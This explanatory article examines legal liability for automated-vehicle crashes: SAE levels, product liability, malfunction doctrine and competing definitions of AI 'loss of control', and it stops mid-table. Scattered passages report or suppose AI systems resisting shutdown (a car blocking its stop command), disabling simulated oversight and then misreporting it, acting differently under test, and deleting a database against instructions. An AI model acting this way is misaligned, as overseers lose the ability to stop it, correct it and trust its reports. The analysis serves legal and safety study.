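# Responsibility for harm caused by automated vehicles: malfunction, misuse and loss of control

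## Levels of automation and the legal routes to responsibility

Automated vehicles are road vehicles in which hardware and software do part or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. Some still need a driver who watches the road, while others carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. When one injures someone, the injured person, the insurers and sometimes a prosecutor have to work out who is responsible. They mostly apply rules that courts and lawmakers wrote for human drivers and ordinary products.

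In a hypothetical crash, a commuter is travelling along a divided highway at dusk with a system switched on that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the traffic ahead. A van with a flat tire is stopped half in the lane, and its driver has got out to look at the wheel. The car does not slow down. The commuter looks up from a phone too late, and the car hits the van and badly injures the van's driver.

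The commuter could be held responsible for not watching the road, and so could their employer if it owns the car. The maker could be held responsible for selling a system that did not brake for a stationary van, or that let the driver look at a phone for so long, and the company that wrote the software for its part in that. If the car had been a robotaxi, the fleet operator could also be responsible. An insurer will probably pay the claim first and dispute liability afterwards. The state may be involved both as the authority that built a highway without a shoulder and as prosecutor. The strength of the case against any of them depends a good deal on what the commuter was supposed to be doing at the time.

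### The SAE levels

Levels of automation are usually described using an engineering standard, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It divides driving into three tasks: controlling steering and speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, and the "fallback", which means responding when the system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. The level depends on whether a person or the system performs each task.

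| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Human, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could go |

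Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. The human must watch the road throughout and, according to a public chart in SAE Update (2022), is driving even with feet off the pedals and hands idle. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task while they are on. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away but must remain able to respond to an alert. SAE International compares this to noticing a ringing telephone without having monitored it. At Level 4, the same person is a passenger. Automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings fall outside the scheme because they act only for a moment and do not change the driver's job.

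Automation levels apply to individual features, so one car can have features at several levels. A sedan might have a Level 2 highway feature and a Level 4 parking feature. After a crash, the relevant level is that of the feature that was in use.

The conditions in the last column of the table make up the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other conditions for which the maker designed the feature. One feature might work only in slow freeway traffic in fair weather, another only inside a mapped city center. Under J3016, a Level 3 or Level 4 system permits its use only inside this domain, while at Levels 1 and 2 the driver decides whether it is appropriate to switch the system on. A driver can therefore use assistance on a road it wasn't designed for without the car preventing it, and the maker and the driver may later disagree about whose mistake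 that was.

A takeover request (in J3016, a "request to intervene") is a Level 3 system's signal that the human must resume driving. The system should keep driving for at least several seconds after the signal. Germany's motor transport authority says a person needs ten seconds, according to Bergmann (2026), *Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of seminar slides on German liability law. If nobody responds, some cars will brake to a stop in the lane with the hazard lights on.

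The driver initiates an override by doing something, such as pressing the accelerator, that displaces part or all of what the system is doing. Systems at Levels 1 to 3 should return control immediately when the driver requests it. A Level 4 or 5 system may delay, for instance in the middle of a tight curve. In many cars with driver assistance, pressing the accelerator cancels the automatic speed control but leaves the automatic steering on, which makes it harder to determine who was driving.

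A driverless car has nobody to take over, so it must be able to stop by itself when it cannot continue. J3016 calls this a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Ideally the car pulls onto the shoulder, turns on its hazard lights and summons help, but the standard also accepts a stop in the travel lane, depending on what has failed. According to an essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, this definition is nearly circular, because if the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a damaged system can still make, then any system that reliably stops qualifies as Level 4, and Level 3 is no longer a separate category.

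The essay proposes judging the stop by what the road and the rest of the vehicle allowed. A car with a broken driveshaft may have to stop in traffic. But a car that loses its sensors after hitting a deer should reach the shoulder if there is a clear one beside it. Stopping in the lane then counts as a failure of the driving system, even if the system could do no better. This distinction helps a motorist who runs into the stationary car, because the maker can no longer lower the standard by leaving out a backup sensor.

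### What is on the road in late 2026

Most driving automation systems available to private buyers are Level 2. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2 despite its name, which Tesla changed to Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called it misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). A Tesla reportedly in this mode struck and killed a pedestrian on Interstate 80 in California (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*). BMW's Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h as long as they keep watching the road. A Mercedes system reviewed in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) carries the label "Level 2++". J3016 rules out fractional and qualified levels because they make the division of roles between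 driver and system unclear, and the driver of a "Level 2++" car has the same role as the driver of any other Level 2 car.

Level 3 systems have become less available in Europe and the United States. Mercedes withdrew its Drive Pilot in January 2026, at least for the time being. Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, noted that American buyers had no other eyes-off system. BMW planned to drop its own Level 3 system, which worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, with that spring's update of the 7 Series. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributed this to expensive sensors and very few occasions to use them. By contrast, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*, reported that General Motors plans to offer an eyes-off system on the Escalade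 IQ.

China is moving faster. It granted its first conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025 and had a second batch under way by October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). In December, TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) described road tests at motorway speeds.

Level 4 vehicles are mostly robotaxis, and nobody sells a Level 5 car. In November 2026, Walford reported that Waymo, the largest American operator, was scaling toward 20,000 vehicles. A month later, Walford reported that a driverless service had newly opened on the Las Vegas Strip and that fleets were growing on three continents. Tesla runs a smaller service in six American metropolitan areas. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that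 Tesla now promises unsupervised driving in customers' own cars for the second quarter of 2027, but only for owners who add their car to its managed fleet.

### Negligence and product liability

The United States has no federal statute on who pays when an automated vehicle crashes, so injured people rely on state law and on types of claims that are much older than the technology. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a law firm advisory, describes the two main types.

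Negligence is the usual claim after a car crash. The injured person must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a loss. This claim is easy to make against the commuter with the phone. Companies can be negligent too, for example if a robotaxi operator skips maintenance or a remote assistant sends a car down the wrong path.

Product liability is a claim against the makers and sellers of a defective product, and it takes three forms. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as one badly soldered radar unit in a batch of good ones, and the maker is generally liable for it even if the factory was careful. A design defect, such as software that predicts pedestrians' movements poorly, is present in every unit. Failure to warn means that the maker did not adequately disclose a danger, such as the limits of the operational design domain.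 The van driver in the invented crash would probably plead design defect and failure to warn alongside negligence.

Design defects raise most of the difficulties, and American courts use two tests for them. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous in a foreseeable use than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits, and in many states the injured person must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have avoided the harm. States differ on which test to use. California has allowed either since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), although its Supreme Court held in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) that the expectations test suits only products that jurors can soundly judge from everyday experience.

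The tests can give different results. Suppose the manual of the commuter's car warns that the system may not react to stationary vehicles. The maker will say that no informed buyer expected it to brake for the van. The van driver's lawyers will reply that the system's name on the brochure and its advertisements suggested otherwise, which is one reason regulators care about names. They may also say that the van driver never bought the car or read its manual. The risk-utility test compares the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent. If a camera that detects a distracted driver costs $40 a car, fitting it to 200,000 cars costs $8 million. If it would have prevented $20 million worth of injuries, leaving it out looks hard to defend. In real cases, experts will dispute both figures.

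Level 3 adds a handover from the vehicle to the human. Greenberg Traurig's advisory points out that both the maker and the human may be exposed to liability when a takeover request comes late or the human does not respond. It says some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 because of this risk, but it names none of them. The cost and limited use that electrive describes are enough to explain the Mercedes and BMW decisions without the liability risk.

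### Owners, insurers and prosecutors

Germany holds the owner of a vehicle strictly liable for the risk of putting it on the road, so an injured person can claim without proving that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. In Bergmann's outline of the German model, the driver can also be liable for negligence and the manufacturer under product liability law, and insurance pays the compensation. The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In most American states, an owner who was not driving is harder to hold liable, unless the driver was an employee at work or someone to whom the owner should not have lent the car.

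Criminal liability punishes the offender, but a conviction does not in itself pay the victim's hospital bills. The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Serious charges such as manslaughter usually also require a blameworthy state of mind, often recklessness or gross negligence. The commuter might lose a civil case over a brief glance at a phone without meeting that requirement. Software has no state of mind in the legal sense, so a prosecutor has to find a person or company whose conduct meets the standard.

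### Causes and shares

Fault leads to liability only if it caused the harm, and lawyers split causation into two questions. Under the "but for" test, something is a factual cause if the injury would not have happened without it. The invented crash would not have happened if the commuter had been watching or if the car had braked, so both failures are factual causes, as is the nail that flattened the van's tire. Proximate causes are the factual causes that are close and foreseeable enough for the law to attach liability to them. A collision is a foreseeable result of a driver not paying attention or a car not braking for stationary vehicles, so a lawsuit would concern those failures rather than the nail.

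Makers often rely on an intervening cause, an event that comes between their conduct and the injury. Here the maker would argue that the commuter's phone use broke the chain of causation. It did so only if it was unusual enough to supersede the maker's conduct, and the industry expects some drivers to stop paying attention when a car steers itself. The maker has a better argument if the driver overrode the system, particularly if the driver had a foot on the accelerator and the system could no longer slow the car. Even then, the injured person can argue that the maker should have expected the override.

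When a crash has several legal causes, most American states divide the loss by comparative fault. Suppose a jury values the van driver's losses at $1 million and assigns 60 percent of the fault to the commuter, 30 percent to the maker and 10 percent to the van driver, who had left the hazard lights off. The van driver bears $100,000 and can recover $900,000, of which the commuter owes $600,000 and the maker $300,000. Now suppose the commuter has $100,000 of insurance and no other money. Where each defendant owes only its own share, the van driver collects $400,000. Where the law makes defendants jointly liable for the whole, the maker must cover the shortfall and pays $800,000. It can therefore be worth suing a carmaker that bears the smaller part of the blame. Many states bar recovery once an injured person's own share of the fault reaches about half, and a few bar it for any fault at all.

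### Why a level does not settle liability

The SAE levels of automation do not determine who is legally liable for harm. SAE International describes them as "technical rather than legal" and warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may mean something else in law. Several legislatures have attached duties to similar categories, but those duties come from the statutes. Still, a fair guess is that people will first sue the driver up to Level 2 and the company from Level 3.

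The levels also describe the role the design assigns to each party, whether or not they perform it. Under J3016, a person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 system still counts as the user who is ready to take over. A court can find that person negligent and still ask why the car had no way to detect this. Similarly, a Level 2 label means the driver is expected to watch the road, but it doesn't settle whether the maker should have designed for drivers who don't.

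Moreover, the maker chooses the level. According to J3016, no test can establish it conclusively, because it reflects what the maker intends the feature to do, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 even when a test driver supervises it. This gives companies some discretion in classifying their systems. Tesla's robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area carry a safety driver. Lambert says this is because California requires companies whose systems go beyond Level 2 to hand over data that Tesla does not want to share.

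## What separates a malfunction from misuse and from loss of control

After a crash, people often say that an automated vehicle malfunctioned when all they know is that it did something unwelcome. The OECD's AI monitor collects news stories about AI and uses AI to label them. One entry, *Robotaxi Malfunctions and Safety Concerns in San Francisco Highlight AI Risks*, groups together navigation errors, stranded passengers, collisions and blocked fire crews from the summer of 2023. The labels are inconsistent even within this entry. The monitor labels the story "San Francisco drives tech; will it drive away robot taxis?" an incident, meaning harm has already been done, in the *Economic Times*, but only a hazard in the *Jakarta Post*.

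Responsibility depends on finer categories than malfunction, misuse and loss of control. The commuter's car that hit the van at dusk may have had a broken radar, which is a malfunction. Or the radar may have worked but the software discarded its readings from stationary objects, as the designers intended, which is a performance limitation. The van driver's injuries would be the same in both cases, but the evidence and possibly the defendants would differ.

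### Kinds of failure

Much of the engineering vocabulary comes from two international standards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by the safety engineer Koopman and the law professor Widen, compares them.

ISO 26262, which covers faults, defines malfunctioning behavior as "failure or unintended behavior of an item with respect to its design intent". A cracked solder joint in one radar unit would count, and so would a coding error that delays braking in every car of the model. Engineers applying the standard rate each hazard by the severity of the possible injury, exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises) and controllability (how easily someone could still avoid the harm). Koopman and Widen point out that controllability is a problematic measure for a car with nobody in it to take control.

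ISO 21448 covers performance limitations, where either the specification left a situation out or the sensors and software are not good enough to handle it. The weakness can stay hidden until a "triggering condition" exposes it, such as a low sun behind a white trailer. Koopman and Widen describe a driver assistance system that repeatedly ran into stopped vehicles and crossing trucks. The manufacturer replied that the system was designed to rely on the driver to avoid such collisions, which in effect denied a malfunction but admitted a performance limitation.

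Misuse means using the system against its instructions, as the commuter did by looking at a phone. The system's design can also be at issue, because ISO 21448 counts the inability to prevent or detect reasonably foreseeable misuse as a performance insufficiency. Koopman and Widen want the system to enforce its own limits, for instance by preventing a driver from engaging a highway-only feature on a road with cross traffic. It is much harder to blame the maker when a driver shows the cabin camera a recording of an attentive face.

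Drivers often have good reason to override the system. A driver may press the accelerator because the car is slow to move off at a junction, and the car should then speed up. If the driver mistakes the accelerator for the brake, the car will also speed up, and the system has again worked as its designers intended. The driver made the error, although a court may still ask whether the car should have accelerated when its cameras were facing a brick wall.

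Outside interference includes hacking, jammed signals and altered road signs. General-purpose AI is vulnerable to a similar attack called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a website or database that an AI agent reads. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment, treats such attacks separately from unintended failures. Interference can also be unintentional. Koopman and Widen mention a line of robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco, reportedly because a nearby concert had overloaded the cellular network. The company had no control over the crowd, but it had chosen to depend on the network.

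An AI system shows rogue behavior when it resists correction or pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. This can result from misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as having goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. A system may become misaligned because developers trained it on an imperfect substitute for what they wanted, or because it drew the wrong lesson from good examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In a hypothetical case, a car trained to finish trips quickly might similarly learn to treat a passenger's stop button as a source of delay.

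A single crash can involve several of these. The commuter's involved misuse and, if the radar was sound, a performance limitation as well.

### How courts infer a defect from a malfunction

Someone who sues over a defective product normally has to identify the defect, which is difficult if the car has burned out. Under the malfunction doctrine, or malfunction theory, American courts sometimes let plaintiffs rely on the malfunction instead. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2021), a product does not ordinarily malfunction unless it is defective, so the malfunction is circumstantial evidence of a defect. An article on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, compares the doctrine to *res ipsa loquitur*, the negligence rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that would not have happened without it.

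Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of American law, is the usual statement of the doctrine. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and a defect that existed at the time of sale must have at least partly caused it. In practice, the claimant offers evidence of the malfunction and then evidence that rules out abnormal use and other reasonable causes, as Beglinger's *A Broken Theory* explains in connection with surgical robots.

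Suppose a driver says that the car braked hard when the road ahead was empty, and a truck hit it from behind. The driver has to show that this happened, that nobody touched the brake pedal and that no repair shop had misaligned the radar. Recorded data may settle some of these points. A driver who floored the accelerator will probably fail to prove a malfunction, because pressing the pedal explains the car's speed.

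"Malfunction" has a wider meaning here than in ISO 26262. Under Faegre Drinker's account, a product can malfunction by performing outside the consumer's reasonable safety expectations. Braking for a shadow could therefore be a malfunction in court even if an engineer would call it a performance limitation.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court limited the doctrine in *Coates v. Ford*. Millentine Coates alleged that the airbags of a 2002 Ford Explorer deployed spontaneously on a highway in the Virgin Islands, causing a loss of control and a crash into a hillside. Porter (2026) wrote for the court that judges most typically allow the inference when the product is lost or destroyed. The court ruled for Ford, holding that the inference is not available while the product can still be inspected.

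The rule makes sense for airbags, since an expert can examine the sensor that fires them, but it could be harsh for people injured by automated vehicles. The car and its software often survive the crash, so the doctrine would not apply, yet an expert may examine a trained neural network for months without finding a line of code to call the defect. If the maker has updated the software remotely since the crash, the version that was running at the time exists only on the maker's servers, and a judge would have to decide whether that counts as available for inspection.

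Makers have another defense when the failure is a known risk of the product. Faegre Drinker reports a case in which the malfunction theory failed for this reason. If the manual warns that the car may brake without cause, the maker can argue that a sudden stop does not imply a hidden defect. Instead of relying on the stop to imply a defect, the injured person would then do better to claim that the design was unreasonably dangerous or that the warning was inadequate.

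### Two meanings of "loss of control"

The loss of control in *Coates* was the motoring kind, unrelated to AI, in which a car leaves its driver's intended path, typically by sliding or spinning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, cite the American road safety regulator for this sense of the phrase. The regulator's description refers to yaw, a car's rotation about its vertical axis. This kind of loss of control can happen to a car with no automation, for example on ice. A robotaxi can also make a dangerous mistake without it, while following its planned path precisely.

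In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system, but the term has no agreed definition. Three official or semi-official texts set very different thresholds for it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets the highest threshold for loss of control. It reserves the term for general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It covers everyday errors in a separate section on reliability. The 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues noted that this left unclear whether a case where recovery was difficult but possible would count. The new wording indicates that it would if recovery were extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older phrase and includes both control that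 people passively give up and control that AI systems actively undermine.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow voluntarily to comply with the AI Act, sets a lower threshold for loss of control. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording does not require the loss to be lasting or severe. However, "model" here means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the law presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter expressly does not apply to AI systems, the products that developers build on such models.

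The lowest threshold is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress. It lists seven kinds of behavior and makes any one of them sufficient:

- acting contrary to instructions or programming
- deviating from rules that designers or operators established
- changing operational rules or safety constraints without authorization
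- operating beyond the intended scope
- pursuing goals other than the intended ones
- subverting oversight or shutdown
- otherwise behaving unpredictably so as to be harmful to humanity

The more natural reading is that each item stands alone, so breaking a single rule is enough. A lawyer could still argue that the word "otherwise" in the last item implies that the other six must also be harmful to humanity. The bill's duties are much narrower than its definition and apply only to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, who would have to submit those systems to a testing program at the Department of Energy.

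### Apollo Research's scale

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works on the risks of advanced AI and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They then proposed three categories. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and of maximum severity, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

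In one classification, the line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from an American government assessment of national risks. Anything below that does not count as loss of control. A robotaxi crash that cost $10 million would be less than a hundredth of the threshold, but a faulty update could reach it by causing an average of $70,000 of damage in each of 20,000 robotaxis.

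The scale is meant to measure both severity and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm as it unfolds), but the group used the same economic estimate for both, so it ranks events by cost. This weakness matters for cars because a car that nobody could stop for a week would rank as a deviation if it only dented a few fenders.

Stix and colleagues also divide the triggers of loss of control into misalignment and "pure malfunctions", which are failures that involve no misaligned aim. A corrupted update that disabled the brakes of a whole fleet would be a pure malfunction. They argue that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because nobody can guarantee that pure malfunctions will not occur. This matters for vehicles because an ordinary bug could do a great deal of harm before anyone suspected a loss of control.

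### Four test cases

Four cases illustrate the differences. In the first, a car brakes hard on an open highway for an obstacle that does not exist, which drivers call phantom braking. In the second, a robotaxi passes a school bus that has stopped to let children off, an error that has led to a recall. In the third, a driver floors the accelerator by mistake while driver assistance is on. In the fourth, which is hypothetical, a car ignores its passengers' stop button and blocks the operator's shutdown command.

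Two academic definitions are wider still. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, use a method from safety engineering that models people, machines and organizations as one control structure. They consider control lost whenever the whole system operates outside its safety constraints, even if every component worked as intended. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, control is always relative to someone, and people can lose it at a low level while keeping it at a higher one.

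| Definition | Phantom braking | Passing a stopped school bus | Driver floors the pedal | Car resists being stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motoring sense | No, if the car holds its path | No | Only if the car leaves the intended path | No, if the car holds its path |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | No | No | No | Only if the AI is general-purpose and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible |
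| European Commission, wording alone | Arguably | Arguably | No | Yes |
| European Commission, within the code's scope | No | No | No | Only if a general-purpose model with systemic risk is behind it |
| U.S. Congress (Hawley-Blumenthal bill) | Yes, if it broke the designers' rules | Yes, if the designers' rules required a stop | No | Yes |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Deviation | Not on the scale | Depends on the damage |
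| Barrett and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the car and driver together | Yes |
| Chin and colleagues | Yes, if it makes the car unreliable | Yes, for an operator that cannot reliably prevent it | Yes, if the driver meant to brake | Yes |

Ordinary robotaxi errors therefore count as loss of control under the wording of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, both academic definitions and, arguably, the literal wording of the EU code. They do not count under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* or for Stix and colleagues.

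In the school bus case, whether control was lost depends on which rules the designers wrote. If they programmed the car to stop for school buses and it did not, it deviated from an established rule. If nobody thought of school buses, there was no rule to deviate from, so the more careless company has the better argument that control was never lost. The definition was written for a testing program, not for lawsuits, and this result makes it a poor guide to liability.

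Stix and colleagues argue against reading the EU code's description of loss of control literally. A literal reading would cover a coding agent that deleted a production database against instructions, or a shopping agent that bought something after its user had only asked for the cheapest option. One of their reasons is that the concrete scenarios in the literature are all much more severe. This is weak evidence of what the drafters meant, since it rests on a dozen scenarios selected for concreteness. Their better reason is that the code lists loss of control as a systemic risk, and such risks must have a significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. The code also says that, in cases of doubt, readers should interpret its list in light of the legal definition of systemic risk, which phantom braking in one car falls far short of meeting.

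Even a car that resists being stopped may not meet the strictest definition of loss of control, because police could box it in or wait for its battery to run down. A fleet that copied its software to new servers and locked out its operator would be more likely to meet it.

### Why the distinction matters for responsibility

The kind of failure affects what a company should have foreseen. Courts generally ask whether the type of harm was foreseeable, without requiring anyone to have predicted the exact sequence of events. For example, a rear-end collision is an obvious result of braking for no reason. Companies nevertheless tend to describe their failures as freak events. In one case Koopman and Widen discuss, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which hit the person, stopped, and then dragged them while pulling over. The company portrayed this as unforeseeable.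 Koopman and Widen reply that, although the initial collision was unusual, a vehicle should not move until it has located the person it just hit.

Foreseeability is harder to judge for rogue behavior. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible but recommends continued monitoring. The *Singapore Consensus* cites evidence that today's AI systems use limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. A company that put a general-purpose model in charge of a car could hardly claim that nobody had raised the possibility. It could argue more convincingly that the risk looked small when it sold the car, which matters in negligence cases and often in design-defect cases.

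Remedies also differ. A mechanic can replace a bad radar unit, and a software update can correct a coding error. A performance limitation may require another sensor or a smaller operational design domain, while misuse may call for better driver monitoring. Retraining and retesting the system may not be enough to fix rogue behavior. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, so a passed test would be weaker evidence that the fix had worked.

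Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control in catastrophes. If control is lost by accident, for example because many systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, automatic circuit breakers can interrupt the process, much as stock exchanges halt trading. An adversarial AI adapts to countermeasures, so he recommends escalating them according to a plan. On a smaller scale, a robotaxi company's circuit breaker is a tested way to stop its whole fleet. If a bad update went out and the company had no such way to stop the fleet, that lack could itself be a basis for liability.

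The classification also helps identify who could have prevented the harm. This may be the supplier for a soldering fault, or the fleet operator for a robotaxi sent onto unsuitable roads. An attacker who sends false signals is clearly responsible but may be impossible to find, so it also matters whether the maker had secured the car against an attack it should have expected. Koopman and Widen warn that it is often easy to blame someone other than the automation, and that doing so to avoid changing anything is unlikely to prevent the next crash.

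### Why the law can usually ignore what the machine "wanted"

Suppose a car that resists being stopped runs over a pedestrian. The pedestrian's lawyers can argue, without having to prove that the car had a goal, that a cheap hardwired cutoff separate from the driving software would have been a reasonable alternative design. In a negligence claim, they would ask what the company had tested and how it had responded to earlier reports. Courts used to handle runaway horses similarly, by asking who had left the horse untied.

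The approach works less well in a few situations. One is when a system continues to learn after sale, because product liability generally requires a defect that existed when the product left the seller. The maker might still be liable for selling a system that could learn something dangerous, but that is a harder case to make. Another is when the machine's records are unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done. A driving system that could do this would make the data that courts use to apportion fault less reliable. The report also notes that liability is difficult to assign when several AI agents interact and nobody can tell when or how the failure began.

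Some philosophers argue that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be blamed. This problem affects tort law less than criminal law, because courts can make a company pay for a defective product under tort law without finding that anyone deserved blame.

### When behavior is learned

A serious objection to the whole classification is that it assumes someone can say what the designers intended. It calls a failure a malfunction if the system did not do what they intended, and a performance limitation if it did. But much driving software learns from examples, and for many situations nobody has written down what it should do. Such software can fail without a broken component or a coding mistake. For example, Koopman and Widen suggest that if the training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, the system might not recognize a construction worker in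 yellow as a worker directing traffic, or even as a person.

One reported robotaxi crash fits several labels. The robotaxi was following an articulated bus, which bends in the middle. Its software tracked the front half of the bus and ignored the back half, and the robotaxi hit the back half. If the designers intended the software to track whole vehicles, this was a malfunction. If the tracking method could not handle a vehicle that bends, it was a performance limitation. If nobody had listed such buses among the things the car would encounter, the specification was incomplete. The crash could even be called misalignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions, since nobody intended the car to hit a bus. Under a definition this broad, the distinction that Stix and colleagues draw between misalignment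 and pure malfunction is hard to apply to simple systems.

The objection is right about the labels, but it matters less for assigning liability. Investigators can often replay the recorded sensor data through another copy of the same software. If the copy makes the same mistake, the weakness is probably in the design and shared by other cars with that software. If it does not, a fault in that vehicle becomes more likely. This test roughly matches the legal distinction between design and manufacturing defects, and investigators can apply it without deciding whether the network was faulty or merely limited. It works less well when the recording is incomplete or the failure depends on timing that a replay cannot reproduce.

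### Koopman and Widen's redefinitions of safety

Koopman and Widen instead conclude from such cases that the standards need a broader idea of safety. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and counts only physical injury or damage to people's health as harm. By that measure, a robotaxi that stops in its lane because it cannot interpret a scene may look safe, even if it blocks a fire engine that other people need. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of interference by robotaxis, and the fire department later raised the figure to 74. None definitively resulted in harm to a person.

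One proposal would require a system to satisfy a set of safety constraints throughout its life, with evidence collected in a structured argument called a safety case. Reducing overall risk would be one constraint, and others could come from traffic law or from fairness to particular groups. For example, an automated system might halve total road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. It would lower net risk, but many people would still find it unacceptable.

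Constraints also cover dangerous behavior that designers intend. One driving automation system was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. This was not a malfunction under ISO 26262, because the system did what its designers intended, but it broke traffic law. Under the proposed definitions, compliance with traffic law could be a safety constraint, and the company could not excuse the violation by showing that rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions. The same reasoning would apply to a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing.

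Under the proposal, the company that writes the safety case has considerable influence over which constraints go into it, and people may disagree about whose interests count. Koopman and Widen accept that designers cannot anticipate every constraint, particularly those that future court decisions will create. They also say they are not redefining legal terms, so a jury would not have to adopt their view. But if an industry standard adopted it, lawyers for injured people could cite a company's departure from the standard as evidence of negligence.

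Their definition of loss includes a note that who is to blame does not affect whether a loss occurred. A company following it would have to record a crash in which a driver floored the wrong pedal, and consider whether the car could have prevented it, even if a court had found the driver entirely at fault.

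## What crash investigations and vehicle data can establish

Whether a malfunction, misuse or an override was involved depends on who or what was controlling the car's speed and steering in the last few seconds before the crash. In the United States, police usually gather the first evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, joins a small number of investigations and recommends changes but cannot impose them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles and can order recalls, investigates separately.

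### How investigators reconstruct control

Investigators start with evidence that does not depend on the car's computers. Tire marks, debris and crushed metal reveal the car's path and approximate speed. A doorbell camera may show whether the brake lights came on, and an engineer who knows the frame rate can calculate the car's speed from how far it moves between frames. Cabin video may show where the driver was looking, as it did after a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

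In most cars, the event data recorder is part of the module that fires the airbags. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) analyzes two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E SUVs. Their recorders stored speed, accelerator position and brake status five times a second for the last five seconds before impact. At 75 mph, the samples are 22 feet apart and the record covers only the last 550 feet. Federal standards for these recorders do not require them to store anything about driver assistance, so a recorder can show that nobody touched the brake without showing whether the car was steering itself.

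Pedal and steering data help to separate the driver's inputs from the system's. In a modern car, cruise control controls the motor electronically without moving the accelerator pedal, so a pedal reading of 40 percent normally means that something pushed the pedal. Steering is harder to interpret because the wheel turns whether a person or the system is steering. Many cars also measure torque, the twisting force that hands apply to the wheel. If the wheel turns without this force, the system is probably steering.

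To find out what the automation was doing, investigators need data from other modules and from the maker's servers. These records use different clocks, so investigators must align them, usually by counting backward from the impact. They may also test a matching car on the same road to see how its system behaves there. This can rule out an explanation even if the original car has burned.

| Record | What it can show | Who can usually read it | How it gets lost |
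|---|---|---|---|
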